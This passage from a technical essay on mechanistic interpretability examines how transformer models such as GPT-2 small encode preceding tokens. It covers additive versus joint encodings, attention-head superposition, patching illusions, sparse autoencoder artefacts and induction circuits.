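α₁² / (α₁² + α₂²)

This cosine is above 0.85 whenever α₂ is less than about 42 percent of α₁. For a head that puts 60 percent of its attention on the previous token and 20 percent on the one before, the cosine is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90. The matching texts would then seem to share only the previous token, even though the head always writes both tokens. So a head labeled "previous token" may write a sum in which that token is only the largest term.

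The "copyrighted work" example also suggests that the mixture varies, because the token two back was noticeable there but not at the next three positions. The heads may attend more to "copyrighted" than to most tokens two back, which would make the encoding depend on the tokens jointly. An additive encoding could also explain the difference if the fixed contribution of "copyrighted" is larger than that of most tokens.

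One of the local-context blocks has a clearer case of several tokens acting as a unit. It encodes only the current token at "for" and at "a", but encodes the whole phrase "for a while" at "while", which Huang and Hahn confirmed by looking at more texts and changing the threshold. They compare this to an internal tokenisation that merges some sequences and leaves others alone, much like the detokenisation that Kamoda and colleagues studied. A fixed sum could produce the same pattern only if "while" contributed unusually little to the block, so a joint term for the phrase is the more natural explanation, though this is a single example.

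By layer 9, Huang and Hahn no longer found a separate block for the previous token, though they reached no clear conclusion about four of the 13 blocks there. The local-context blocks cover longer stretches of text, such as a subordinate clause, and a new block contains what the induction heads have retrieved. The model may have reused the space once the induction heads had read the previous token, or it may have merged the token into a summary of the clause.

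### What the method assumes

The blocks are orthogonal because the method requires it. If GPT-2 small stored the previous token and the topic in subspaces at 60 degrees to each other, the method would still return orthogonal blocks, and it would have to either merge the two or put some of one into the other's block. The patching result shows that patching one 64-dimensional block is enough to change what the induction heads use, but it doesn't show that everything else in the stream is orthogonal to the previous token.

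The method also partly determines the block sizes, because it starts with 32-dimensional blocks and can only merge them, so every block has a multiple of 32 dimensions. The previous token's block has 64 dimensions, the width of one attention head in GPT-2 small. This match is weak evidence that a single head writes most of the information, because 64 is also the smallest size that the method can reach by merging. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that quantities with few possible values, such as sentiment, probably occupy subspaces too small for the method to isolate.

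The method kept the current token's blocks separate from the previous token's, even though neighbouring tokens depend on each other. At the threshold of 0.04 that Huang and Hahn used, two blocks of 32 dimensions merge only if they share more than 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats of information, and larger blocks have to share more. Adjacent tokens may share less than that. If they do, the result shows that the two tokens are separable in the activations, but it isn't evidence that the model treats them as independent.

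### One pair of weights behind several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues worked from the weights instead. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Their four-layer model used about 10,000 pieces in total, about 205 of which were needed at a typical position.

The clearest previous-token head is in the second layer, where the query matrices have 15 pieces in use and the key matrices have 48. Each pair of a query piece and a key piece adds a term to the attention score between two positions. The strength of the pair's interaction depends on the distance between the positions, because the model uses rotary position encoding.

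The pair responsible for attention to the previous token consists of a query piece that matters at 96.7 percent of positions and a key piece that matters at 99.8 percent. Since both are active almost everywhere, the pair mostly adds a fixed curve to the attention scores, high at short distances and weak or negative further back. This curve therefore has much the same role as the positional kernel Gibson found for heads in GPT-2 small.

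The curve is present in several heads, so removing the query piece reduced attention to recent tokens in all of them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on the average attention at each distance. The curve falls off gradually, so the token two back also gets some of the extra attention. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe the pair as producing both previous-token and "recent token" behaviour.

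They then asked whether the heads move the same information. For each pair of heads in the layer, they measured the overlap between the read subspaces and between the write subspaces, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. They compared the results with those for random matrices. Among the five heads that seem to be involved, the read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more.

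Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak and treat them as weak evidence that the heads carry information from different parts of the stream. If so, the layer could copy more information about a token than one head could.

Subspaces that overlap at the random level are still partly shared. Each head in this model has 128 dimensions, and the stream has 768. Ignoring the weighting by activations, the expected overlap between two random 128-dimensional subspaces is equivalent to 128²/768, or about 21, shared dimensions. The layer's six heads would exactly fill the stream if they wrote to orthogonal subspaces, but the measurements don't suggest that training has made them orthogonal.

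The comparison is also between heads, so it doesn't show whether tokens at different distances are written to separate subspaces. A head uses the same OV circuit for every token it attends to, so even if two heads wrote to completely separate subspaces, each could still write the previous token and the one before it into the same directions.

Take a simple case. Head A gives the previous token a weight of 0.6 and the one before it 0.2. Head B gives each of them 0.3. The two heads write to separate subspaces, and both copy the same information about a token, which we can write as a for the previous token and b for the one before. The stream then contains

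A: 0.6a + 0.2b

B: 0.3a + 0.3b

A later layer can subtract two thirds of B's output from A's, which leaves only 0.4a. So the two tokens are linearly separable even though each head mixes them.

Now suppose the heads read different information. For example, A might copy a token's grammatical class while B copies its meaning. A's output is then a mixture of two tokens' grammatical classes and B's is a mixture of their meanings, so subtracting one output from the other doesn't separate the tokens. The low read overlap that Bushnaq and colleagues found is closer to this case. Spreading the behaviour over several heads seems to give the current position more information about recent tokens, but it doesn't by itself separate them by distance.

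### Why one attention behaviour spreads over several heads

Attention-head superposition offers one explanation of why training would spread the behaviour in this way. Just as a vector can represent more features than it has dimensions, a layer might be able to carry out more attention behaviours than it has heads. (Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to keep the term for cases where the behaviours do outnumber the heads.)

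Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) contains a toy model of this. The model has to use two attention heads to reproduce the output of a layer with five, each with its own random attention pattern and OV circuit. It receives the five patterns and learns to mix them into two, using the same mixture for the five OV circuits.

Let m_k be the pair of numbers that describe how much of behaviour k goes into each of the two heads. If A_k is the attention pattern for that behaviour and W_k its OV circuit, the two heads together compute

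Σ_k Σ_l (m_k · m_l) A_k W_l x

where x stands for the residual stream at all positions. The terms with k = l are the ones the model wants, since they pair each pattern with its own OV circuit. In the other terms, information that belongs to one behaviour moves according to another's attention pattern. The strength of this interference is the dot product m_k · m_l, just as it is for features in ordinary superposition.

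If the five vectors m_k were evenly spaced around a circle, each would have a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.31 with its two nearest neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When most entries of the OV circuits were zero, the trained model's arrangement strongly resembled those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The researchers tended not to see superposition when the OV circuits were dense.

That condition matters for the previous token because a head that copies a whole token has to move a lot of information at once, which probably requires a fairly dense OV circuit. The toy model may therefore be a better guide to narrow behaviours, such as detecting "it" before "is", than to copying the whole previous token.

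### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), looked for the same effect in a real language model with 18 layers. They trained networks called multitoken transcoders to imitate one of the model's layers. Each had 100,000 features and worked in three steps:

1. An encoder at each position determines which features are active there.
2. Each active feature moves to later positions. It uses its own fixed mixture of the attention patterns that the real heads produce.
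3. A decoder at the destination turns each feature into a single output direction.

When each feature was restricted to a single head's attention pattern, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features connected seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. The restriction would do little harm if every attention behaviour belonged to one head, so Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for attention-head superposition, though they ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary. The comparison covers everything attention does in a layer, not just what previous-token heads do.

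Some features also had a positive weight on the current token and a negative weight on the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues call this pattern common and suggest it might detect changes between tokens, similar to edge detectors in images. Such a feature writes f(c) − f(a) along a single direction, where f is the strength of some property of a token, c is the current token and a is the previous one. The output is zero when both tokens have the property equally or when neither has it.

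In this case, tokens at different distances share a direction, and the model may well need their difference. But the transcoder gives each feature only one output direction, regardless of how far back the information comes from, so it would tend to describe the model in terms of shared directions, much as neighbour distance minimisation describes it in terms of orthogonal ones. The negative weight, however, comes from fitting the real model.

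The researchers also tested whether attention behaviours fall into two types, with some moving a single dimension and others copying large chunks of a vector. They grouped features that use the same mixture of heads and found that group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. Many behaviours may therefore copy more than one property of a token but less than its full identity. Different heads may copy different amounts of the previous token, which would explain why it's hard to say how many dimensions it takes up.

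Attention behaviours may be spread across layers too. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together and compared it with a separate autoencoder for each layer. The joint version needed about half as many active features for the same error. A search for the previous token in one layer's output may therefore find only part of it.

### Measuring overlap between subspaces

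Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use a measure that depends only on which directions a head can read or write, not on how strongly. The projection kernel of two subspaces S and S′, each with m dimensions, is

PK(S, S′) = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_m

Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in S and any direction in S′, θ₂ is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. The total is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal, m if they are identical, and 10 if they share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise orthogonal, so the kernel works as a count of shared dimensions. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream, the expected value is 64²/768, or about 5.3.

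Yamagiwa and colleagues compared what earlier heads write with what later heads read. In GPT-2 small, the write subspaces of previous-token heads such as head 11 in layer 4 and head 6 in layer 5 are among those that overlap most with the directions induction heads use for their keys. The write subspace of head 11 in layer 4 also has a large overlap with what many other heads read, so those heads could use its copy of the previous token, although the overlap alone doesn't show that they do.

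This fits well with the finding by Merullo and colleagues that previous-token heads and the heads that use them don't communicate through one or two dimensions. An older measure, the composition score, emphasizes the directions with the largest weights, so it can miss a broad channel in which no single direction stands out. The projection kernel counts all directions equally. Since a token's identity needs many dimensions, the projection kernel should be better at detecting its transfer.

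The kernel also has the opposite weakness, since it counts every direction two heads share in full, even those the model hardly uses. The measure Bushnaq and colleagues used avoids this because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also examined a two-layer model without MLPs. Two previous-token heads in its first layer each overlapped strongly with the keys of the strongest induction head, while all the other pairs compared had small overlaps. The two first-layer heads may still write to different places, because the induction head could read one half of its key directions from one head and the other half from the other.

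### The token two back

In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn found no separate block for the token two positions back. Where they could detect that token, it was in the previous-token block or the blocks for local context. The weights that Bushnaq and colleagues traced also send it through the same heads as the previous token, with less attention. Both findings favour a shared subspace over one subspace for each distance, but neither is strong evidence. The cosine threshold could hide a weak contribution anywhere in the residual stream, and Huang and Hahn's method would miss any block with fewer than 32 dimensions.

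None of these studies changes the token two back while keeping the previous token fixed. Huang and Hahn's patching test could do this if researchers found a later head that depends on the token two back. Heads that continue repeated sequences of several tokens are natural candidates. A simpler check would calculate the projection kernel between the write subspaces of the previous-token head and the look-back-two head in the small TransformerLens model. A value near zero would mean that these two heads write tokens from the two distances into separate subspaces, and a value near the full head width would mean that they use the same one.

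Even if the tokens share a subspace, the previous token may be easy to read from it if its weight is clearly the largest, like that of the heaviest token in the calculation for the look-back-two head. An induction head that needs only the previous token could then use the shared subspace as a previous-token subspace. A component that can subtract the previous token's contribution could also recover the token before it.

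## How to test whether an encoding is a sum of tokens or contains joint terms

If an encoding is additive, replacing one token with another changes the vector by the same amount whatever the neighbouring tokens are. We can check this by running a model on every pairing of a few tokens at one position with a few at another. Statisticians call this a factorial design and analyse the results with analysis of variance (ANOVA).

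### Splitting an activation into parts

As before, let a be the token one back and b the token two back, and keep the current token fixed. Write h(a,b) for the activation vector at the current position, averaged over several contexts. Then

h(a,b) = μ + α(a) + β(b) + γ(a,b)

The activation vector for a token pair (a,b) can be written as μ + α(a) + β(b) + γ(a,b), where μ is the average over all pairs, α(a) is the average over pairs containing a, minus μ, and β(b) is the same for b. The remainder, γ(a,b), is the joint term for the chosen tokens, since α and β account for everything a sum can express.

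*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to study how models represent a word in a grammatical class, such as "walk" as a verb. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) applies a similar split to position and context.

Take the texts "social security and", "national security and", "social media and" and "national media and". Suppose that at "and", the activation has these values along some direction:

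| | "social" two back | "national" two back |
|---|---|---|
| "security" one back | 6 | 3 |
| "media" one back | 2 | 1 |

The mean is 3. "Security" adds 1.5 and "media" subtracts 1.5, while "social" adds 1 and "national" subtracts 1. The additive part for "social security" is 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5, and γ is the remaining 0.5. γ is −0.5 for "social media" and "national security", and 0.5 for "national media".

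There is a quicker way to see that these values are not additive. Replacing "national" with "social" adds 3 before "security" but only 1 before "media". The difference is the contrast

h11 − h12 − h21 + h22 = 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2

If an encoding is additive, the contrast is zero for every such set of four pairs. In a two-by-two grid, γ is plus or minus a quarter of the contrast.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) summarises a larger grid by its interaction proportion, the share of the variance between cells that comes from γ. This share depends on the size of the grid. For example, a threshold neuron might output 1 for "social security" and 0 for everything else. With two tokens at each position, γ accounts for only a third of the variance, and α and β account for the rest. With K tokens at each position, γ's share is (K − 1)/(K + 1), or 82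 percent for K = 10. The contrast for the original four pairs stays at 1 however many tokens we add.

Noise can also look like a joint term. The average for each pair comes from a limited number of contexts, so the estimate of γ is never exactly zero, and small errors add up over hundreds of coordinates. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the contexts into two halves, estimate γ separately in each, and take the dot product of the two estimates instead of the squared length of one. The real γ is in both halves and contributes its full squared length, while independent errors cancel on average.

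### Where the joint term comes from

A joint term can arise in the softmax of an attention head, in normalisation or in an MLP.

Suppose a head attends only to the two tokens. Its weights are in proportion to 1 for every token except b₂, which counts three times as much. Writing a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ for the vectors the head copies, its output is

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | ½a₁ + ½b₁ | ¼a₁ + ¾b₂ |
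| a₂ | ½a₂ + ½b₁ | ¼a₂ + ¾b₂ |

The contrast is ¼(a₁ − a₂) because b₂ takes attention away from whichever token is next to it. As with " sap" and "iens", the joint term points along a direction the additive part already uses.

Normalisation can also create a joint term. Suppose a's part of the vector has length 12 and is at right angles to b's part. If b's part has length 9, the whole vector has length 15, and normalising it to length 1 shrinks a's part to 0.8. If b's part has length 16, the whole vector has length 20, and a's part shrinks to 0.6. So a component that reads only a's subspace still receives a signal that depends on b. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that subspaces interfere through this shared scaling factor unless they are "orthogonal spheres", meaning that the subspaces are at right angles and all vectors within a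 given subspace have the same length, which keeps the total length constant. Position-specific subspaces would also need this property for later layers to read each token without influence from the others. The effect may often be small, since Gibson found the scaling factor nearly constant in GPT-2 small's first layer.

A threshold neuron can write its output in a direction that no single token uses, whereas the softmax and normalisation cannot, so the direction of the joint term γ is a clue to its origin. In six pretrained transformers, Houghton and colleagues found an interaction between word and grammatical class that grew from layer to layer and partly overlapped with the directions for the word and the class. The softmax and normalisation would produce such an overlap, but an MLP could too.

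The test is cleaner in the first layer, before the MLP acts. At that point the joint term γ can come only from the softmax, because normalisation has so far acted on each token's embedding separately. Fixing the attention weights at their averages over all pairs should therefore remove γ.

We would also expect a small γ from almost any nonlinear network. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how much the next token depended on a word, its class and the combination of the two. Even when the next token did not depend on the combination, networks with a ReLU developed a joint term, which purely linear networks cannot do. At the widest hidden layer, the term's median share was 0.0056, but its confidence interval excluded zero in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. A reliable but tiny γ is therefore poor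 evidence that a model treats a pair of tokens as a unit. To count as good evidence, γ should at least be larger for real phrases than for arbitrary pairs.

### A sum over layers is not a sum over tokens

Each attention layer and each MLP adds one term to the residual stream, but this doesn't show that an encoding is a sum of tokens. As Hewitt explains in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a single term can depend on several tokens jointly, as a phrase neuron's output does.

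Adding a vector v to the stream at layer 5 changes the inputs to layers 6 to 10, which then compute different outputs through nonlinear MLPs and normalisation. The vector at layer 10 therefore doesn't just change by v or some simple function of v, as it would if the stream were linear in its earlier contents. Hewitt points out that even a network with no residual connections is a "sum over layers", with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the others, so being such a sum doesn't guarantee linearity.

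Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way. But this is an experimental finding that researchers have to establish case by case.

Similarly, dividing one vector among its source tokens proves little about whether the encoding is additive. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) does this for any hidden state by replacing each MLP's activation function with a linear approximation that matches it on that input. The parts add up exactly to the hidden state. However, the approximation changes with the input, so the part assigned to "social" before "security" can differ from the part assigned to it before "media". In an additive encoding, the two parts would be the same.

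An additive encoding can still have effects that don't add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) argues that later computation can make the effects of features reinforce or suppress one another, even when a linear decoder adds the features together. It proposes removing different subsets of features and checking whether the joint effect equals the sum of the individual ones. For two tokens, we can test whether the vector is a sum of one term per token, and separately test whether the effects of those terms on the rest of the model add up.

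### Two attention heads that identify a pair

Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* shows how attention alone can compute a joint function of two tokens. Their model has one layer with two heads and no MLP or normalisation. In the sequences that matter, the last token is 0, exactly two earlier tokens are from 1 to 4, and the rest are noise. Each unordered pair, such as {3, 4} or {3, 3}, has its own correct completion, so the model has ten completions to learn.

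The current token is always 0, but the information a head should copy from a 3 depends on the other token, which the head may not be attending to. Greenspan and Wynroe call this "OV-coherent" superposition, to distinguish it from the superposition in an earlier toy model, where a source token had to supply different information to different current tokens.

In the solution they describe, each head attends to only one token, following a strict order of preference:

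| Head | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2, then 3, then 4, then 1 |
| 1 | 1, then 4, then 3, then 2 |

Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to the 3, which it would not do if the sequence contained a 2. The other token must therefore be 1, 3 or 4, and the head raises the scores for {1, 3}, {3, 3} and {3, 4}. Head 1 attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, and raises the scores for {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {4, 4}. {3, 4} is the only pair whose score both heads raise. The same procedure gives the right answer for all ten pairs.

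The joint dependence comes entirely from the softmax. When 3 and 4 are present, head 0 outputs the vector for 3. If we replace the 3 with a 1, it outputs the vector for 4 instead, so the 4's contribution depends on the other token.

This model also shows why one contrast isn't enough, since a test on a few convenient tokens could miss the joint term. If we cross the tokens 2 and 3 in one position with 4 and 1 in the other, head 0 always attends to the 2 or the 3, and head 1 always attends to the 4 or the 1, so the encoding is exactly additive on these four pairs. If we cross 3 and 1 with 4 and 1 instead, head 0's output has a contrast equal to its vector for 1 minus its vector for 4.

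The task doesn't require a joint term. A single head could attend equally to both tokens and add up their contributions. For example, each token could add 2 points to every pair that contains it once and 3 points to the pair that contains it twice. For 3 and 4, the pair {3, 4} gets 4 points, {3, 3} and {4, 4} get 3 each, and no other pair gets more than 2. For two 3s, {3, 3} gets 6 points and no other pair gets more than 4. The right answer always gets the highest score, even though each score is a sum of the two tokens' separate contributions. Greenspan and Wynroe found that one head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions. So a model's ability to respond correctly to pairs of tokens is not evidence that it encodes them jointly.

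The experiments did not vary how often the important tokens occur, and heads with fewer than three dimensions sometimes split their attention in ways that are harder to interpret. It is an open question whether heads in large language models divide tokens between them by having opposite preferences.

### Tests for irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define formally when a multi-dimensional feature is more than a combination of simpler ones. Their definition looks at how the feature's values are distributed. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its space and then cut the coordinates into two parts, p and q, that meet either of these conditions:

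- The parts are statistically independent, so that P(p,q) = P(p)·P(q). The feature is then separable.
- The feature is a mixture of non-overlapping cases, and in one of these cases q is always zero.

An irreducible feature meets neither condition under any rotation. Real activations rarely meet a condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that any one projection of the feature places in a narrow band around zero. In GPT-2, the days of the week lie on a circle with a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48. By both measures, the circle seems harder to break up than typical groups of features in the same model.

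We can apply this to a pair of tokens by plotting the four vectors for two choices of a and two of b. If the encoding is additive, they form a parallelogram, since replacing b moves the vector by the same amount for either a. If α and β also lie in orthogonal subspaces, the parallelogram is a rectangle, and we can rotate it so that one coordinate depends only on a and the other only on b. If all four pairs are equally common, the mutual information between these coordinates is zero and the feature is separable.

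A slanted parallelogram fails this test because no rotation makes its coordinates independent. The separability index therefore tests for orthogonality as well as for a sum. It would correctly distinguish position-specific subspaces from overlapping ones, but a high score doesn't imply a joint term. The contrast isolates the joint term, since it is zero for any parallelogram.

Ordinary text also complicates the test. Suppose "social security" and "national media" each make up 40 percent of the examples, and "social media" and "national security" each make up 10 percent. Even if the four vectors form a perfect rectangle, the best rotation leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information, because the words themselves are dependent. The test therefore needs text in which the experimenter has combined the tokens independently.

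The mixture condition helps determine whether the previous token is one feature or many. Huang and Hahn liken each of their groups of mutually exclusive features to a single irreducible feature. Under the formal definition, whether a group is irreducible depends on how tightly the model packs its features. If every token had its own orthogonal direction, the group would be a mixture, like Engels and colleagues' example of a code with one direction per dog breed. With 50,000 tokens in 64 dimensions, nearly every token has some component along any direction we choose, so the group is no longer a mixture.

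Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are purely statistical and do not involve intervening on the model. In a separate test, they intervened on the circles to see whether two larger models use them to calculate dates.

### Joint terms that a model does not use

A linear probe shows that some information is available in the activations, but not that later layers use it. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example of this difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

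Researchers used prompts in which an event runs from a date in month A to one in month B, which is as long as the time between month C and a month the model has to supply. They varied the three months independently and split the activation at the last token into a mean, one part for each month, one for each pair and one for all three. All three pairwise parts had a clear structure that followed the difference between the two months.

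They then subtracted one part at a time and let the model continue. With nothing subtracted, the right answer was among the model's top three guesses about 85 percent of the time. Removing the part for A and B sharply reduced this rate around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way part did so from about layer 18 onwards. Removing the part for B and C, or for C and A, made almost no difference at any layer, so the model hardly used these parts for this task, even though a probe could have read either of them from the activations. Control experiments suggested that this pairwise structure can arise simply because the tokens occur in the same text.

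The reverse test kept only the mean and one joint part. In later layers, the mean plus the three-way part gave better answers than the full activation. The task requires the model to combine the three months, so this result doesn't show how often models form joint terms for neighbouring tokens. But subtracting a measured joint term directly tests whether it matters, and the same method would work for "social security".

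Probes are also less reliable when tokens tend to occur together. A probe trained on ordinary text to detect "security" one position back may rely partly on β(social), because "social" often comes before "security". If it does, it will do worse on new combinations of tokens. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail to generalise to new combinations of familiar features.

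### Patching through a dormant pathway

Activation patching does test what the model uses, but patching a subspace can create an effect that isn't there in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

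The unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch achieves this without changing h₃. It uses the variation in h₁ to turn on h₂, which is inactive for every real input.

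Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, in the task where the model chooses between two names. They measured how much a patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one:

| What they patched | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| One learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% |
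| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One learned direction in that residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching one direction in the MLP seemed to have a far larger effect than patching the whole MLP, but most of that effect depended on variation that the next matrix normally discards, so the researchers concluded that it was an illusion. They did have independent evidence for the direction in the residual stream, and argue that patching there is less prone to this illusion.

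Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the criterion also rejects directions that do carry the signal, such as h₃ in the three-unit network. If we remove the part of h₃'s direction that has no effect on the output, the same patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated this second objection. They explain that several components usually share a signal, so one that accounts for half of it matters even if it rarely changes the final answer.

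A large effect from patching a learned direction is not enough to show that the network itself uses that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposing effect. Training that rewards larger effects tends to find such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned subspace with a patch of the whole vector at the same place. By that standard, the effect of the learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream is also somewhat inflated.

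Even if patching succeeds with a subspace trained to control how a model responds to the token two back, the model may not use such a subspace in normal operation. Taking the subspace from α and β is safer because they are averages of activations, computed without searching for a large effect. Huang and Hahn's patching result for the previous token in GPT-2 small has the same advantage because their method does not use the model's output.

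### Sparse autoencoders and tokens that occur together

A sparse autoencoder has learned units called latents, each with its own direction. A latent that fires on "social security" but not on either word alone does not show that the model has a direction for the phrase, because the autoencoder can learn such a latent even if the model only adds the vectors for the two words.

Suppose the two words have orthogonal directions of length 1, so the activation for the phrase is their sum, with a length of √2. The autoencoder can reconstruct it perfectly with two latents, each with an activation of 1, or with one latent that points halfway between the two words' directions, with an activation of √2. A common sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second. If the phrase is frequent enough to justify its own latent, training favours the single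 latent.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates a related effect, called absorption, with four known features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 also included feature 0's direction, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing when both features were present. If "Angeles" occurred only after "Los", a latent for "Angeles" could absorb the direction for "Los" in the same way.

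Later work treats composite latents as a general limitation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that sparsity encourages them whenever two factors often occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites a toy demonstration by Anders and colleagues in which autoencoders found composed features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. We would need texts in which the tokens occur apart, since more data of the same kind would not help.

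*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an autoencoder may cover a single circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents, depending on how many latents it has in total. The number of latents for previous tokens or phrases is therefore a poor guide to how many separate directions the model uses.

### An experiment to separate the three views

One test uses 40 nouns that can form compounds in either order, including some established phrases such as "stock market". Every ordered pair of different nouns appears before the same current token in 20 contexts, which gives 1,560 pairs and 31,200 texts. The experimenter records the residual stream at the current token after each attention layer and each MLP.

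To test for a sum, one can hold out a fifth of the pairs, leaving each noun paired with many others in both positions, then fit μ, α and β to the remaining pairs by least squares and predict the held-out vectors. Holding pairs out matters because a flexible enough regression can match any set of vectors it is fitted to. If the encoding is additive, the errors will be no larger than the noise between contexts. If the softmax or normalisation adds a joint term, many pairs will have modest errors. If the model has phrase directions, the errors will be much larger for "stock market" than for "market stock".

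A useful first check is to run the analysis on artificial activations that are exact sums, where it should find no joint terms. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses such data for sparse autoencoders, with 10, 50 or 100 known features in 50 dimensions.

Next, we can compare α with β. The same nouns occur at both distances, so we can check whether α(market) and β(market) point in the same direction. If one head writes both tokens with fixed weights, the two vectors will be parallel. We can also use the projection kernel to measure the overlap between the subspaces that α and β span, which have at most 39 dimensions each. In GPT-2 small, two random 39-dimensional subspaces overlap by about 2 dimensions.

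These comparisons describe the encoding, but they don't show what the model uses. An intervention can test that by changing one token's contribution at a time, adding β(b′) − β(b) to the stream at the current position and leaving everything else unchanged. The model should then respond as if the token two back were b′, and the effect should be close to that of copying in the whole vector from a text that contains b′. The change has to be at the current position only, because replacing the token in the text would also alter the vectors at earlier positions, which later heads can read. Repeating the test on held-out pairs shows whether the replacement works next to any neighbour.

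| Test | One subspace for each distance | A sum in one subspace | Phrase directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on held-out pairs | At the level of noise | At the level of noise, or modest across many pairs | Large for established phrases |
| α and β for the same noun | Orthogonal | Nearly parallel if one head writes both | No prediction |
| Changing β(b) alone | Components that read only the previous token barely respond | Some of those components also respond | The joint term still matches the old phrase |

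One can test the phrases by subtracting γ(a,b) and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. The control is to subtract a random vector of the same length from the same position. If predictions get worse only when the real γ is subtracted, and only for established phrases, the model uses a joint term for those phrases. If this effect first appears after a particular MLP, and the vectors before it were additive, that MLP has turned a sum of tokens into a phrase direction.

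## What the encoding implies for matching repeated phrases

Suppose a news story contains "Martin Jones resigned" and later reaches "Martin Jones" again. "Resigned" is a reasonable guess for the next word, even if the name never occurred in training. To make that guess, the model has to find the earlier mention and copy the word after it. How reliably it finds that mention depends on how the vector at each position in the story encodes the few tokens before it.

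### The two-step induction circuit

Matching a single token takes two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies each token into the vector at the next position, so in "Jones resigned", the vector at "resigned" contains "Jones". When "Jones" appears again, an induction head compares it with these copies. The copy at "resigned" matches, so the head attends there and raises the score of "resigned" as the next token.

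Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the circuit accounts for much of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

Let W₁ be the previous-token head's OV matrix and W_QK the induction head's combined query and key matrix. The attention score from position i to position j is

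e(i)ᵀ W_QK W₁ e(j−1)

For the circuit to work with any token, this score has to be high when the two tokens are the same and low when they differ. The product W_QK W₁ must therefore act roughly like a multiple of the identity matrix.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed this structure forming in a small model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs. Each training sequence had 64 tokens and included a random block of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice. At first the model only learned which tokens were common. At around 2,000 training steps, the diagonal of W_QK W₁ suddenly stood out, the main directions that the first head writes lined up with those that the second head reads, and the model began to copy. It could also copy blocks that were longer than those in training or had a different mix of tokens. A one-layer model only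 ever learned which tokens were common.

When Song and colleagues drew the blocks from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the model did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise the blocks if the pool was small. So a model that keeps seeing the same few phrases can learn them individually, while more varied repetition makes it more likely to learn a circuit that matches any token.

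### Why a position stores a token for later use

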